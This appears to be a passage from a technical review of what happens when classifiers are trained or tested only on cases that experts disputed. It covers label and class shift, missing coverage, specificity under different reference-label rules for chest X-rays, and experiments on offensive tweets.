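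An adjudicator from the same pool with no particular leaning gives a positive label with probability *q*, which does not move the classifier's boundary. Suppose instead that the adjudicator leans mildly positive, tripling the odds of a positive label from *q*/(1 − *q*). The ideal classifier would then flag every case with *q* above 0.25, and nearly half of the 128 disputed scans would have positive labels. The extra false alarms would all be cases with *q* between 0.25 and 0.5, which experts themselves find doubtful, and raising the threshold to 0.75 would remove them. The clear negatives would score only 0.06, and the adjudicator would have to multiply their original odds by 49, rather than 3, before the classifier flagged them.

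An adjudicator who leans toward one label is an example of what Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, calls annotation shift, a change in how the same underlying state is labelled. She simulated two hospitals whose patients had the same range of disease severity but whose experts used different severity thresholds for calling the disease present. A model trained on one hospital's labels made mostly one kind of error when tested against the other's, and the imbalance reversed when she swapped the hospitals. In the most extreme settings, the share of predictions that were too high differed from the share that were too low by as much as 50 percentage points. Changing the average severity by a similar amount, with the labelling threshold fixed, produced much smaller imbalances. Lopsided errors are therefore a reasonable sign of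 a shifted labelling threshold, but they don't prove one, because a change in how the disease appeared in the measurements produced a similar imbalance in another of her simulations.

### Selection by features and selection by class

The example also assumed that the classifier receives every feature on which *q* depends. Whether this holds determines what kind of problem the selection creates. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes two simple ways training data can differ from the cases a classifier is used on. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of features changes, but a case with given features is as likely to be positive as before. In a *class shift* (also called prior probability shift), the share of positives changes, but positives and negatives each look the same as before.

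Selection produces a covariate shift when a case's chance of being chosen depends only on its features. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) gives the formal condition:

P(selected | features, label) = P(selected | features)

If the features determine *q*, selecting disputed cases meets this condition for a further expert's vote, which is positive with probability *q* whether or not the first three experts disagreed. For the majority label of the original three, selection meets the condition only loosely. It changes the probability of a positive majority from 3*q*² − 2*q*³ to *q*, but the probability stays on the same side of 0.5.

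A class shift changes the probabilities themselves. If the developer keeps a share *k*₁ of the positives and *k*₀ of the negatives, chosen at random within each class, every case's odds of being positive in the training set are *k*₁/*k*₀ times its odds in use. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) correct for this by dividing the odds by the training set's ratio of positives to negatives and multiplying them by the ratio expected in use. This changes every case's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking does not change.

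The class correction does harm when applied to the wrong kind of shift. In the collection of scans, a developer may notice that 32% of the disputed labels are positive, against 10% overall, and apply the correction. The correction would multiply all the odds by 0.23 and turn a borderline score of 0.5 into 0.19. The original score was already right, because half of the experts would call the scan positive. At an unchanged threshold, the classifier would then miss every true positive with *q* between 0.5 and 0.81. The developer cannot tell from the rise in positive labels alone which shift has occurred.

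Selecting disputed cases does produce a class shift if a case's features don't show how difficult it is. In Raykar and colleagues' basic model, an expert's chance of recognising a true positive doesn't depend on the case's features, and neither does the chance of clearing a true negative. If experts recognise 80% of positives and clear 95% of negatives, three of them will split on 48% of the positives but only 14% of the negatives, so a positive is 3.4 times as likely to enter the disputed set. Even if a faultless adjudicator then labels that set, a classifier trained on it will overstate the odds that a case is positive by a factor of 3.4. At a threshold of 0.5, it will flag every case with at least a 23% chance of being positive. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, but dividing the classifier's odds by 3.4 corrects both. If the experts were better at recognising positives than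 at clearing negatives, the shift would go the other way.

Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not entirely realistic, since nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. Real disputes probably lie between the two extremes, with some of the difficulty visible in the features and some hidden. When cases look alike to a classifier trained on majority labels, the probability it learns for them is then an average of their *q* values, weighted by *q*(1 − *q*). Cases that divide the experts almost evenly get the most weight, so they pull that probability towards 0.5.

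Dockès and colleagues give an example of selection that depends on information hidden from the model. A model estimates tumour volume from a CT scan, whose brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of a contrast agent. Discarding scans because they are too noisy does not change the relation between image and volume. But if patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, a given brightness corresponds to a different average volume in the training data than in the hospital, and the model learns the wrong relation.

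### Missing coverage

*Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a covariate shift can make any classifier perform worse unless the classifier already gives the best possible prediction for every combination of features. Real classifiers are limited. A model that can fit only straight lines, for example, fits the region where the training data are dense, because its errors elsewhere hardly affect the training.

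Dockès and colleagues showed this with data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models to predict whether participants smoked, using 90,000 people from one age range, and tested the models on 9,000 people from another. On older participants, models trained on younger people did worse than models trained on older people. Gradient boosting, a flexible method, outperformed a linear model whether or not the training and test ages differed.

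One remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that the selection removed. In the collection of scans, the correct weight is 1/[3*q*(1 − *q*)], or 17 for a clear scan and 1.3 for a borderline one. The 50 clear negatives would again count as 850. But the three clear positives would have to represent 50, so a single odd scan among them could distort the classifier. In the UK Biobank test, reweighting helped the linear model and made gradient boosting worse. Reweighting also requires knowing how common each kind of case is in use. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that the usual corrections for covariate shift assume that the mix of features in use is known, while those for class shift have to work without knowing the mix of labels.

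Reweighting cannot help when some kind of case is absent from the data. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure dataset that contains only men, which no set of weights can make representative of women. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) call the requirement *common support*, meaning that every combination of features and outcome in the target population must have some chance of being selected. Disputed cases meet this requirement in principle if no *q* is exactly 0 or 1, but the chance of a dispute becomes very small as *q* approaches 0 or 1. Three experts disagree on about one case in 17 when *q* = 0.02 and on one in 334 when *q* = 0.001.

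Gaps in the training set lead to false alarms if the missing cases are negatives that differ from positives only in a feature that is also missing. Suppose that the experts look for a bright spot on the scan, and that 170 of the 850 clear negatives have a spot as large as those of the clear positives. Each of these 170 also has a surgical scar beside the spot, so almost every expert judges the spot harmless and *q* is 0.001. The expected number of disputed scans with a scar is only 0.5, so the training set probably contains none. Spot size predicts the labels of the disputed scans, but if none of them has a scar, the classifier cannot learn that a scar indicates a harmless spot.

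Such a classifier would flag all 50 clear positives, but also the 170 clear negatives with scars. Its specificity on clear negatives would fall to 80%, with more than three false alarms for every clear positive. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because the clear positives and the scarred negatives get the same scores. The AUC on the clear scans would be 0.90, whereas a classifier that took account of the scars could reach 1.

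Researchers who study selected groups call this problem range restriction. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) warns that correlations in a narrowly selected group of students depend as much on how the group was selected as on a trait's real predictive power. A weak correlation between a trait and performance in such a group therefore does not show that the two are unrelated.

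Selection may also create patterns that don't hold more widely. ChaosNLI contains sentence pairs for which exactly three of the original five annotators chose the winning label. In an earlier study of ChaosNLI, Choi found more disagreement about sentences with certain logical operators, such as negation. When a sentence with such an operator was compared with one without it, the sentence with the operator was more disputed 28 percentage points more often than it was less disputed. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) repeated the comparison on about 30,000 pairs from the datasets that ChaosNLI was drawn from. The difference disappeared, and all seven comparisons pointed slightly the other way, by at most 6 points. The sizes are not strictly comparable because the two studies measured disagreement on different scales, and Choi was predicting disagreement, not a yes-or-no label.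 Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that relations among disputed cases hold for all cases.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight collections of images and text. As the test data became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant, which for a classifier is close to the average training label. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker internal signals, so that the network's built-in constants determine the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

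Kang and colleagues did not study disputed labels, but their finding suggests that if a classifier is trained only on disputed scans, its scores for clear negatives and clear positives would both drift towards 0.32, the average disputed label. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would then miss clear positives, which is the opposite of the claim. With a threshold of 0.1, it would flag clear positives and clear negatives alike. The two groups would be hard to tell apart at any threshold. The drift might be slight, since clear scans probably differ less from disputed scans than some of Kang and colleagues' test images, such as sketches, differed from the training photographs.

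### Why clear positives might escape

Nothing so far explains why missing coverage should harm specificity but not sensitivity. The chance of a dispute, 3*q*(1 − *q*), is the same at *q* = 0.98 as at *q* = 0.02. When positives are rare, the disputed set covers clear positives worse than clear negatives, with only three of the former and 50 of the latter. Suppose 20 of all 50 clear positives have no bright spot, and experts recognise them by a distorted outline so striking that nobody disputes it. The disputed set would contain almost no distorted outlines, so the classifier would miss all 20 and its sensitivity on clear positives would fall to 60%.

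The claim therefore holds only if the classes are asymmetric. The features that vary among disputed cases must be enough to identify the clear positives, but some true negatives must share those features and differ from positives only in ways that disputed cases do not show.

This asymmetry is plausible when a positive label means that some finding, such as a spot on a scan, is present to a sufficient degree. Experts then disagree about faint findings. A classifier that learns from their disputes that larger spots are more suspicious will correctly extend the rule to the largest spots and give low scores to scans without any. The rule fails only on negatives that have a large spot with an obvious innocent explanation, which the experts all dismiss. The asymmetry is much less plausible when positives come in several unrelated kinds and some are unmistakable. For example, if all annotators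 recognise an explicit threat in an online post, that post never enters the disputed set.

How a developer defines a dispute can also create the asymmetry. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the HateXplain annotators disagreed about 950 posts in the test set, including 68% of the offensive posts, 51% of the hateful ones and 36% of the normal ones. In 405 of the 950, the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. If a developer trained a classifier on every disputed post to separate harmful posts from normal ones, those 405 would be positives that all the annotators agreed were harmful. The training set would contain no negatives that all the annotators agreed were normal, because those posts would not count as disputed.

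A developer can produce the same imbalance directly by keeping all the positives and only the difficult negatives. This is common in document retrieval, where a model learns to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones. *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (Zhan et al., 2021) analyses training on a fixed set of "hard negatives", which are irrelevant documents that an earlier system ranked near the top. It shows that a model could make no errors on this training set and still rank a relevant document almost last in the whole collection, because the training never measures errors on the other irrelevant documents. Hard negatives are useful for search engines, whose users look only at the first few results, and the paper recommends them if the developer keeps updating the set during training. When the set is fixed, Zhan and colleagues add randomly chosen irrelevant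 documents with a small weight. Their hard negatives are not disputed cases, and the result is a worst case, but it shows that leaving out easy negatives can cause errors that do not show up in the training data.

### Predictions

The predictions from these derivations depend on the conditions. Each row of the table compares a classifier trained only on disputed cases with one trained on majority labels for all cases. Unless otherwise noted, the labels are majority labels from three experts and the threshold is 0.5.

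| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, both votes kept | No better than chance | No better than chance | No |
| Features determine *q*, flexible model, ample data | Same | Same | Not needed |
| Few cases, so labels are mostly noise | Lower | Lower | No |
| Any positive vote counts | 1 | 0 | No |
| Unanimity required | 0 | 1 | No |
| Soft labels, threshold below 0.33 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
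| Adjudicator leans positive | Same or higher | Lower | Yes |
| Experts miss positives more often than they raise false alarms, and features hide which cases are hard | Higher | Lower | Yes |
| Disputed cases lack the features that clear some suspicious negatives | About the same | Lower | No |
| Disputed cases lack the features that identify some clear positives | Lower | About the same | No |

The claim that specificity falls while sensitivity stays about the same, read literally, best fits the row on suspicious negatives. That explanation applies only if the features partly predict which cases will be disputed. Doctors' disagreements about retinal photographs meet this condition, but the disagreements in HealthBench may not, because models could barely predict them from the text. If disputes were unrelated to the features, the disputed cases would look like a random sample of all cases,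 and no kind of negative would be missing from them.

Looking at which cases produce false alarms should help to separate the explanations. A leaning adjudicator should cause them mainly on cases that experts find doubtful, and missing coverage mainly on cases that experts find easy. Adding some consensus negatives to the training set should also help to separate the two. With a flexible model, this should remove many of the false alarms that come from missing coverage, provided that the added cases include suspicious-looking ones. It should do little about an adjudicator's lean, because the adjudicator did not rule on the added cases.

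## Measuring sensitivity and specificity when the test labels are disputed

Researchers need a test set with reference labels to find out which cases a classifier wrongly flags, but experts dispute test cases just as they dispute training cases. How researchers handle the disputed test cases can change a classifier's measured specificity by more than 30 percentage points, which is enough to create or hide the loss of specificity that the claim predicts.

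### One classifier, several specificities

The worked example below uses data from *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026). Elangovan, Xu and colleagues asked several general-purpose AI models whether each of 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset showed conditions such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Five radiologists had read the X-rays independently. The paper reports accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, but not specificity. The counts below reproduce the published cardiomegaly scores for Google's Gemini 3, but because those scores are rounded, the counts for disputed X-rays could be off by a few.

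| Radiologists' votes | Majority positive, flagged | Majority negative, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4 of 6 | 13 of 156 |
| 4–1 | 61 of 73 | 43 of 123 |
| 3–2 | 54 of 72 | 35 of 70 |

If the researchers drop every disputed X-ray, specificity is 143/156, or 92%. If they label each X-ray by majority vote, there are 91 false alarms among 349 negatives, so specificity is 74%.

They could also count each X-ray in proportion to its votes, as Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, recommend. An X-ray with one positive vote in five then counts as 0.2 of a positive and 0.8 of a negative. The negatives add up to

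156 + 0.8 × 123 + 0.2 × 73 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 72 = 339.8

and the flagged part of them to

13 + 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 61 + 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 54 = 102.2

so specificity is 1 − 102.2/339.8, or 70%.

| Treatment of disputed X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 67% | 92% |
| Labelled by majority | 79% | 74% |
| Counted in proportion to votes | 67% | 70% |
| Labelled negative | 67% | 58% |
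| Tested alone, labelled by majority | 79% | 60% |

A "unanimous" rule could mean either dropping the disputed X-rays or labelling them negative, but specificity is 92% if they are dropped and 58% if they are labelled negative. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026) takes the safer approach of defining its test labels at thresholds of three, four and five votes from its five raters.

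The comparison between the first row (consensus X-rays) and the last (disputed X-rays) is more worrying. Specificity is 32 points lower in the last row, while sensitivity is no lower. This is the pattern the claim predicts, but both rows show the same classifier, and Elangovan and colleagues did not train it on these labels. A study that tested one classifier on consensus cases and another on disputed cases could therefore appear to confirm the claim even if training had no effect.

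Diagnostic researchers call this the *spectrum effect*, the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed in a high-risk population typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-risk one. The X-rays fit this pattern. The majority called 43% of the disputed X-rays positive but only 4% of the consensus ones, and the consensus negatives are mostly hearts that are clearly not enlarged. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that specificity also depends on which other conditions people without the disease have.

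A score from a narrow group is still valid for that group, so some researchers prefer "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias". Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve "bias" for variation that also changes the likelihood ratio, and therefore the probability of disease after a positive result. The likelihood ratio of a flag is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. Here it is 8 for the consensus X-rays and 2 for the disputed ones, so a doctor who relied on the consensus figure would trust flags on disputed X-rays far too much.

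### Expected accuracy and expected F1

Low scores on disputed cases don't necessarily mean that a classifier is bad. Elangovan and colleagues work out what an expert would score, using a model that they compare to a coin toss. Let *p* be the share of experts behind the majority label, which is *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. They assume that a further expert chooses the majority label with probability *p*, independently for each case. That expert's expected accuracy, sensitivity and specificity then all equal *p*. If *m* is the share of positives,

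expected precision = *mp* / [*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)]

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

If an expert has a probability *p* of 0.6 of matching the majority on each of 100 cases, the chance of matching on 80 or more is about one in 60,000. If *p* is 0.9, the chance is 99%. F1 also depends on prevalence. If *p* is 0.9 and only 1% of cases are positive, an expert's expected F1 is 0.15.

Three further radiologists had read the CheXpert images, which allowed Elangovan and colleagues to check the model. Across conditions, their accuracy averaged 95% where the original five were unanimous and 63% where the five split three to two, close to the predicted 60%. The gap between radiologists and AI models also depended on agreement. These are the F1 scores for detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

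| Votes | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Gemini 3 looks slightly better than the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays and much worse on the unanimous ones. For cardiomegaly, the overall scores are nearly equal, at 0.68 for radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3, but the scores on unanimous X-rays are 0.70 and 0.35. The unanimous scores are uncertain because only six of those X-rays were positive. Disputed cases also made comparisons between AI models misleading. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the three-to-two splits and worse on the unanimous X-rays.

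Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that expected accuracy on such splits is 60% whoever does the classifying. Suppose 70% of the expert pool would call a case positive. Two randomly chosen experts would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a classifier that always gives the majority answer would agree with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time. A classifier can therefore beat individual experts on disputed cases without luck, although it would need to predict the majority answer.

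When experts themselves score poorly, researchers should report results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases, the number of annotators and the share of positives at each level. They should also treat an adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion.

### Consensus and the size of the panel

Hiring more annotators doesn't remove the problem. Kljajic and colleagues simulated panels of 3 to 15 raters marking seizures in newborns and held the overall level of agreement constant. As the panel grew, keeping only unanimous samples discarded more of the data, because each added rater is another chance for disagreement. If the vote share *q* is 0.9, three raters all agree 73% of the time, but fifteen do so only 21% of the time.

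Majority voting discards no cases, but the average majority's share of the votes fell as the panel grew. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a majority of three raters always has at least 67% of the votes, while a majority of fifteen can have as little as 53%. A panel of three therefore makes the same cases look more settled than they are.

Keeping only unanimously labelled samples can also discard a much larger share of one class than of the data overall. In the Helsinki recordings, only one of the three raters marked a seizure in 5.8% of samples, two did in 2.8% and all three did in 9.8%. Dropping the disputed samples removes under 9% of the data, but it removes 22% of the majority-vote seizures and only 7% of the majority-vote negatives. In a second dataset, from Cork, the disputed samples are only 1.2% of the total, but they are nearly as many as the unanimous seizures, which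 make up 1.4%. Kljajic and colleagues say researchers should always report the share discarded. The Helsinki figures are a reason to report it for each class.

They also recommend a set of measures, all calculated on held-out data:

- at least one balanced measure, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only when a detector does well on both classes
- sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged samples that are truly negative)
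- agreement on seizure burden, the minutes of seizure per hour
- a test of whether the detector could stand in for an expert

For the last of these, researchers replace each expert in turn with the detector and recalculate Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The detector passes if average agreement doesn't fall by more than a margin based on the ordinary variation among the experts. Kljajic and colleagues applied the full set to a published detector from 2019. Its AUC was 0.908, but its sensitivity and precision were both 73%. It also failed the replacement test, although an earlier study had reported that it was not inferior to experts.

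Measured performance also depends on the unit in which researchers count false alarms. Many seizure studies count a seizure as detected if the detector's output overlaps it at all, and report false detections per hour. Under these rules, a detector that signalled a seizure continuously would detect every seizure and might have only one, very long false detection.

### Re-judging only the apparent errors

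When a classifier and the reference label differ, evaluators can ask another expert which was right. Diagnostic researchers call this discrepancy analysis, or discrepant testing. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. Since the expert re-examines only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree, errors can be changed to successes but not the reverse. Measured sensitivity and specificity can therefore only rise or stay the same.

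If a further judge settles only the cases where the model and the label disagree, the scores would improve even if the judge guessed. On the cardiomegaly X-rays, Gemini 3 had 91 false alarms and 32 misses against the majority label. If the judge settled those 123 cases by tossing a coin, about half of the false alarms would become true positives and about half of the misses would become true negatives. Sensitivity would rise from 79% to 91% and specificity from 74% to 86%.

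Laboratory medicine still uses this practice. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared a new test for respiratory viruses with an established one, and used a third test only on specimens where the two differed. It counted a specimen as positive if two of the three tests detected the virus, so the new test's own result helped determine the label used to score it. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took a better approach, investigating the discrepancies and reporting the findings but leaving the performance figures unchanged.

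Another solution is to re-judge some of the cases on which the classifier and the label agree. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026), haematologists reviewed every image on which a white blood cell classifier and the label differed, and sorted each as a label error, a classifier error or ambiguous. They also reviewed training images on which the two agreed, sampled at random from each class. A sample like this can be used to estimate how often the classifier and the label are both wrong.

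*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) analyses a related difficulty with comparing two classifiers only on the cases where they differ. Suppose classifier A flags ten cases that B does not, the two agree on everything else, and four of the ten are positive. B makes two fewer errors than A, but A has the higher F1 if B's F1 is below 0.8 and the lower F1 if it is above 0.8. The labels on those ten cases are therefore not enough to rank the classifiers by F1.

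A reference standard can make a test look more accurate than it is, even when no labels are re-judged. According to *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, a stricter standard might raise measured sensitivity, particularly if the standard is correlated with the test. Where no trusted standard exists, the preferred terms in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* are "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity.

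### Weighting errors by how far annotators agreed

Counting cases in proportion to votes treats every vote as a lasting opinion, although some votes are slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the slips before measuring agreement. They tried to estimate the share of annotators who would agree with a classifier's decision if each gave their *primary label*, the one they would choose most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly.

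The researchers start with how often annotators contradict themselves. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability *f*, they disagree with themselves at a rate of *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), so *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2. When a share *v* of the votes is positive, the estimated share of positive primary labels is (*v* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*). The researchers then draw new test labels from these corrected shares and calculate the usual measures.

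In Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments with a vote near six to four. That makes *f* 17.6% and turns a 60% vote into an estimated 65%. (The paper's own worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

For one toxicity classifier, the correction lowered AUC from 0.973 to 0.726 and sensitivity from 83% to 50%. Even a classifier that always matched the majority would have a sensitivity of only 49% and an AUC of 0.734. The AUC of a classifier that outputs only yes or no is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the majority-matching classifier's specificity must be about 97%. Scoring it against individual opinions therefore halves its sensitivity but barely lowers its specificity, the opposite of the claimed pattern. This is plausibly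 because toxic comments are rare, so a large share of all "toxic" votes comes from dissenters on comments that the majority accepted.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, take the opposite approach and discount errors on disputed cases. They assign each case a cost,

cost = |ln[(positive votes + 1) / (negative votes + 1)]|

and divide the total cost of the misclassified cases by the total cost of all cases. They call the result normalized excess cost. With five votes, a case costs 1.79 if the vote is unanimous, 0.92 if it is four to one and 0.29 if it is three to two. On the cardiomegaly X-rays, Gemini 3's error rate of 24.6% becomes an excess cost of 18.1%. If the same costs are applied to the negatives alone, specificity is 82%. One of Kang and Mussmann's own classifiers, trained on Jigsaw, had an error rate of 5.3% and an excess cost of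 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had also divided the annotators.

This measure can't test the claim by itself because it doesn't separate false alarms from misses. On Jigsaw, its ranking of methods was almost unrelated (correlation 0.02) to the ranking by F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity. Kang and Mussmann also warn that developers could use it to excuse poor performance on cases that seem ambiguous only because the annotators included few people from the group concerned. The measure could still help explain a loss of specificity, because it should penalize false alarms from an adjudicator's lean lightly and those from missing coverage heavily.

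### The minimum report

Before anyone believes that training on disputed cases has lowered a classifier's specificity, the study should report:

1. **The comparison.** Researchers should train a second classifier on the same number of cases from the full range, and test both on the same held-out cases in their natural mix.
2. **The reference labels.** Readers need to know how many annotators judged each case, which label rule the researchers used, and what share of each class they dropped. Any re-judging should include a random sample of agreements or leave the main figures unchanged.
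3. **The four counts at each level of agreement.** With true and false positives and negatives for each split of the votes, at a threshold fixed in advance, readers can recalculate specificity under whichever rule they prefer. The most telling count is of false alarms on negatives that every annotator cleared, because a doubtful label is an unlikely excuse for those. Lionetti and colleagues ask for the release of the individual annotations as well.
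4. **Ranking**, measured by the AUC or by specificity at equal sensitivity.
5. **False alarms per true alarm**, at the prevalence expected in use.
6. **Uncertainty intervals.** Gemini 3 caught four of the six hearts that all five radiologists called enlarged, and the 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from 22% to 96%. A study with so few clear positives can't establish that sensitivity was preserved.

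## Experiments that vary the agreement level of the training data

No published study seems to have trained a classifier only on cases that experts disputed and then reported its sensitivity and specificity. The claim that such a classifier would still catch most positive cases but raise more false alarms is therefore a hypothesis. Some researchers have trained on disputed cases alone, but they used crowd workers' labels or reported one combined score. Others kept every case and changed only how they labelled the disputed ones.

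### Tweets with three-to-two votes

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test. The researchers collected 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement, and five crowd workers judged whether each one was offensive. To limit careless votes, the researchers put a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five, rejected the batch if the worker got it wrong, and removed workers whose accuracy on these tweets was below 70%.

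The workers split three to two on 28% of the tweets, including "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". Leonardelli and colleagues found that many of these tweets lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular or contained rhetorical questions. They concluded that the splits mostly came from different readings of the tweets, not carelessness. A later review of 2,570 disputed tweets from the collection supports this, as it found annotation errors in only 12.

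The researchers then built three training sets of 900 tweets, one for each level of agreement. Half of each set was offensive by majority vote, so the sets differed in agreement but not in size or class balance. They trained BERT, an early language model, on each set and tested it on tweets from all three levels. The table gives the F1 scores, and its last row shows results for a larger training set that combines two levels.

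| Trained on | All test tweets | 5–0 tweets | 4–1 tweets | 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 tweets, 5–0 | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 900 tweets, 3–2 | 0.639 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 1,800 tweets, 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.755 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

Training on three-to-two tweets lowered F1 by 0.107 overall, and by a similar amount on each of the three topics. Leonardelli and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that clearer tweets are better training data even for classifying three-to-two tweets. With equal amounts of training data, the classifier trained on three-to-two tweets did slightly better on them than the one trained on clearer tweets (0.567 against 0.552). Training on clearer tweets gave a score of 0.574, but with twice as much data. A classifier trained on random labels scored about 0.5 on the full test set, so none of these classifiers learned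 much about the three-to-two tweets.

*Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019), which predicts the word that people would naturally use for an object, also trained a model on 453 concepts on which two annotators agreed and tested it on the 65 on which they disagreed. It concluded that cases that are difficult for people are also difficult for a classifier. Testing the claim would require the reverse, with training on disputed concepts and testing on agreed ones.

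The larger loss in the tweet experiment was on unanimous tweets, where F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.662. Noisy labels are one possible reason. If the workers vote independently, the majority label of a three-to-two tweet with a vote share of 0.6 is wrong 40% of the time, and 900 such labels may be too few for the errors to average out. The labels did contain some information, though, because F1 fell from 0.639 to 0.505 when the researchers replaced them with random ones. They take this as an argument against settling disputed cases by a coin toss.

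Missing coverage is the other possible reason, but only if a tweet's text partly predicts whether people will dispute it. The evidence on this is mixed. In preliminary tests, BERT was poor at telling ambiguous tweets from clear ones. But the researchers had also run five classifiers on the tweets before collecting any votes. The workers split three to two on only 8% of the tweets that all five classifiers had called harmless, compared with 27% to 36% in every other group. A training set of three-to-two tweets would therefore contain few plainly harmless ones.

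A further comparison gives some support to the missing-coverage explanation. The researchers first trained BERT on a large general collection of abusive and ordinary tweets, which gave an F1 of 0.667. Adding the 900 three-to-two tweets raised this to 0.683, and adding the 900 unanimous tweets instead raised it to 0.757. The three-to-two tweets therefore helped a little when the classifier had already seen clear cases, and their disadvantage relative to the unanimous tweets shrank from 0.107 to 0.074. Missing coverage would explain the smaller gap, but any extra data might have narrowed it.

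The disadvantage grew when the researchers tested on a topic absent from the training data. A classifier trained on 600 tweets from two topics scored 0.719 on the third when annotators had labeled the training tweets unanimously, and 0.567 when they had split three to two. What the classifier learned from disputed tweets was apparently more specific to their topics.

### What an F1 score leaves open

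The claim predicts more false alarms on unanimous negatives, but a lower F1 can result from false alarms, missed positives or both. If half of the test tweets are offensive, as in the training sets, then

F1 = 2*s* / (1 + *s* + *f*)

where *s* is sensitivity and *f* is the false alarm rate. Suppose that the classifier trained on unanimous tweets had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 74%, which would give the published F1 of 0.746. At least two very different changes would lower it to about 0.639:

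| | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unanimous tweets (supposed) | 75% | 74% | 0.746 |
| Only specificity falls | 75% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Only sensitivity falls | 59% | 74% | 0.64 |

The middle row shows the pattern the claim predicts, and the bottom row shows the opposite. If the published F1 is instead an average over both classes, it is even less informative, because on a balanced test set a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity has the same average F1 as one with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

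Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that 11.4% of tweets on these topics are offensive. At that prevalence, someone using the classifier in the middle row would get 6.2 false positives for each true positive, compared with 3.4 for the classifier in the bottom row.

The experiment therefore shows that disputed tweets can be worse training data than unanimous ones, but it doesn't show which kind of error increases. The result is also dated, because BERT is small by current standards and learned much less about offensive language in pretraining than recent models do.

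### Larger language models on the same tweets

In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with larger language models. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models with publicly available weights, on 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement and on combinations of levels. The table shows the percentage of test tweets each model classified correctly.

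| Trained on | Llama, all | Llama, 5–0 tweets | Llama, 3–2 tweets | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 70.9 | 85.2 | 54.1 | 69.8 |
| 5–0 only | 75.8 | 89.0 | 58.2 | 80.2 |
| 4–1 only | 77.0 | 90.4 | 59.7 | 80.4 |
| 3–2 only | 74.0 | 86.5 | 56.3 | 80.1 |
| All three levels | 84.2 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 83.9 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that training on disputed tweets improves detection. It did improve detection over no training, even when the models were trained only on tweets that split annotators three to two. But Llama did slightly worse than when it was trained on unanimous tweets, and Qwen did no differently. The large gains came from combining tweets with different levels of agreement. The combined sets seem to have been two or three times as large as the single-level sets, so part of the gain probably came from having more data.

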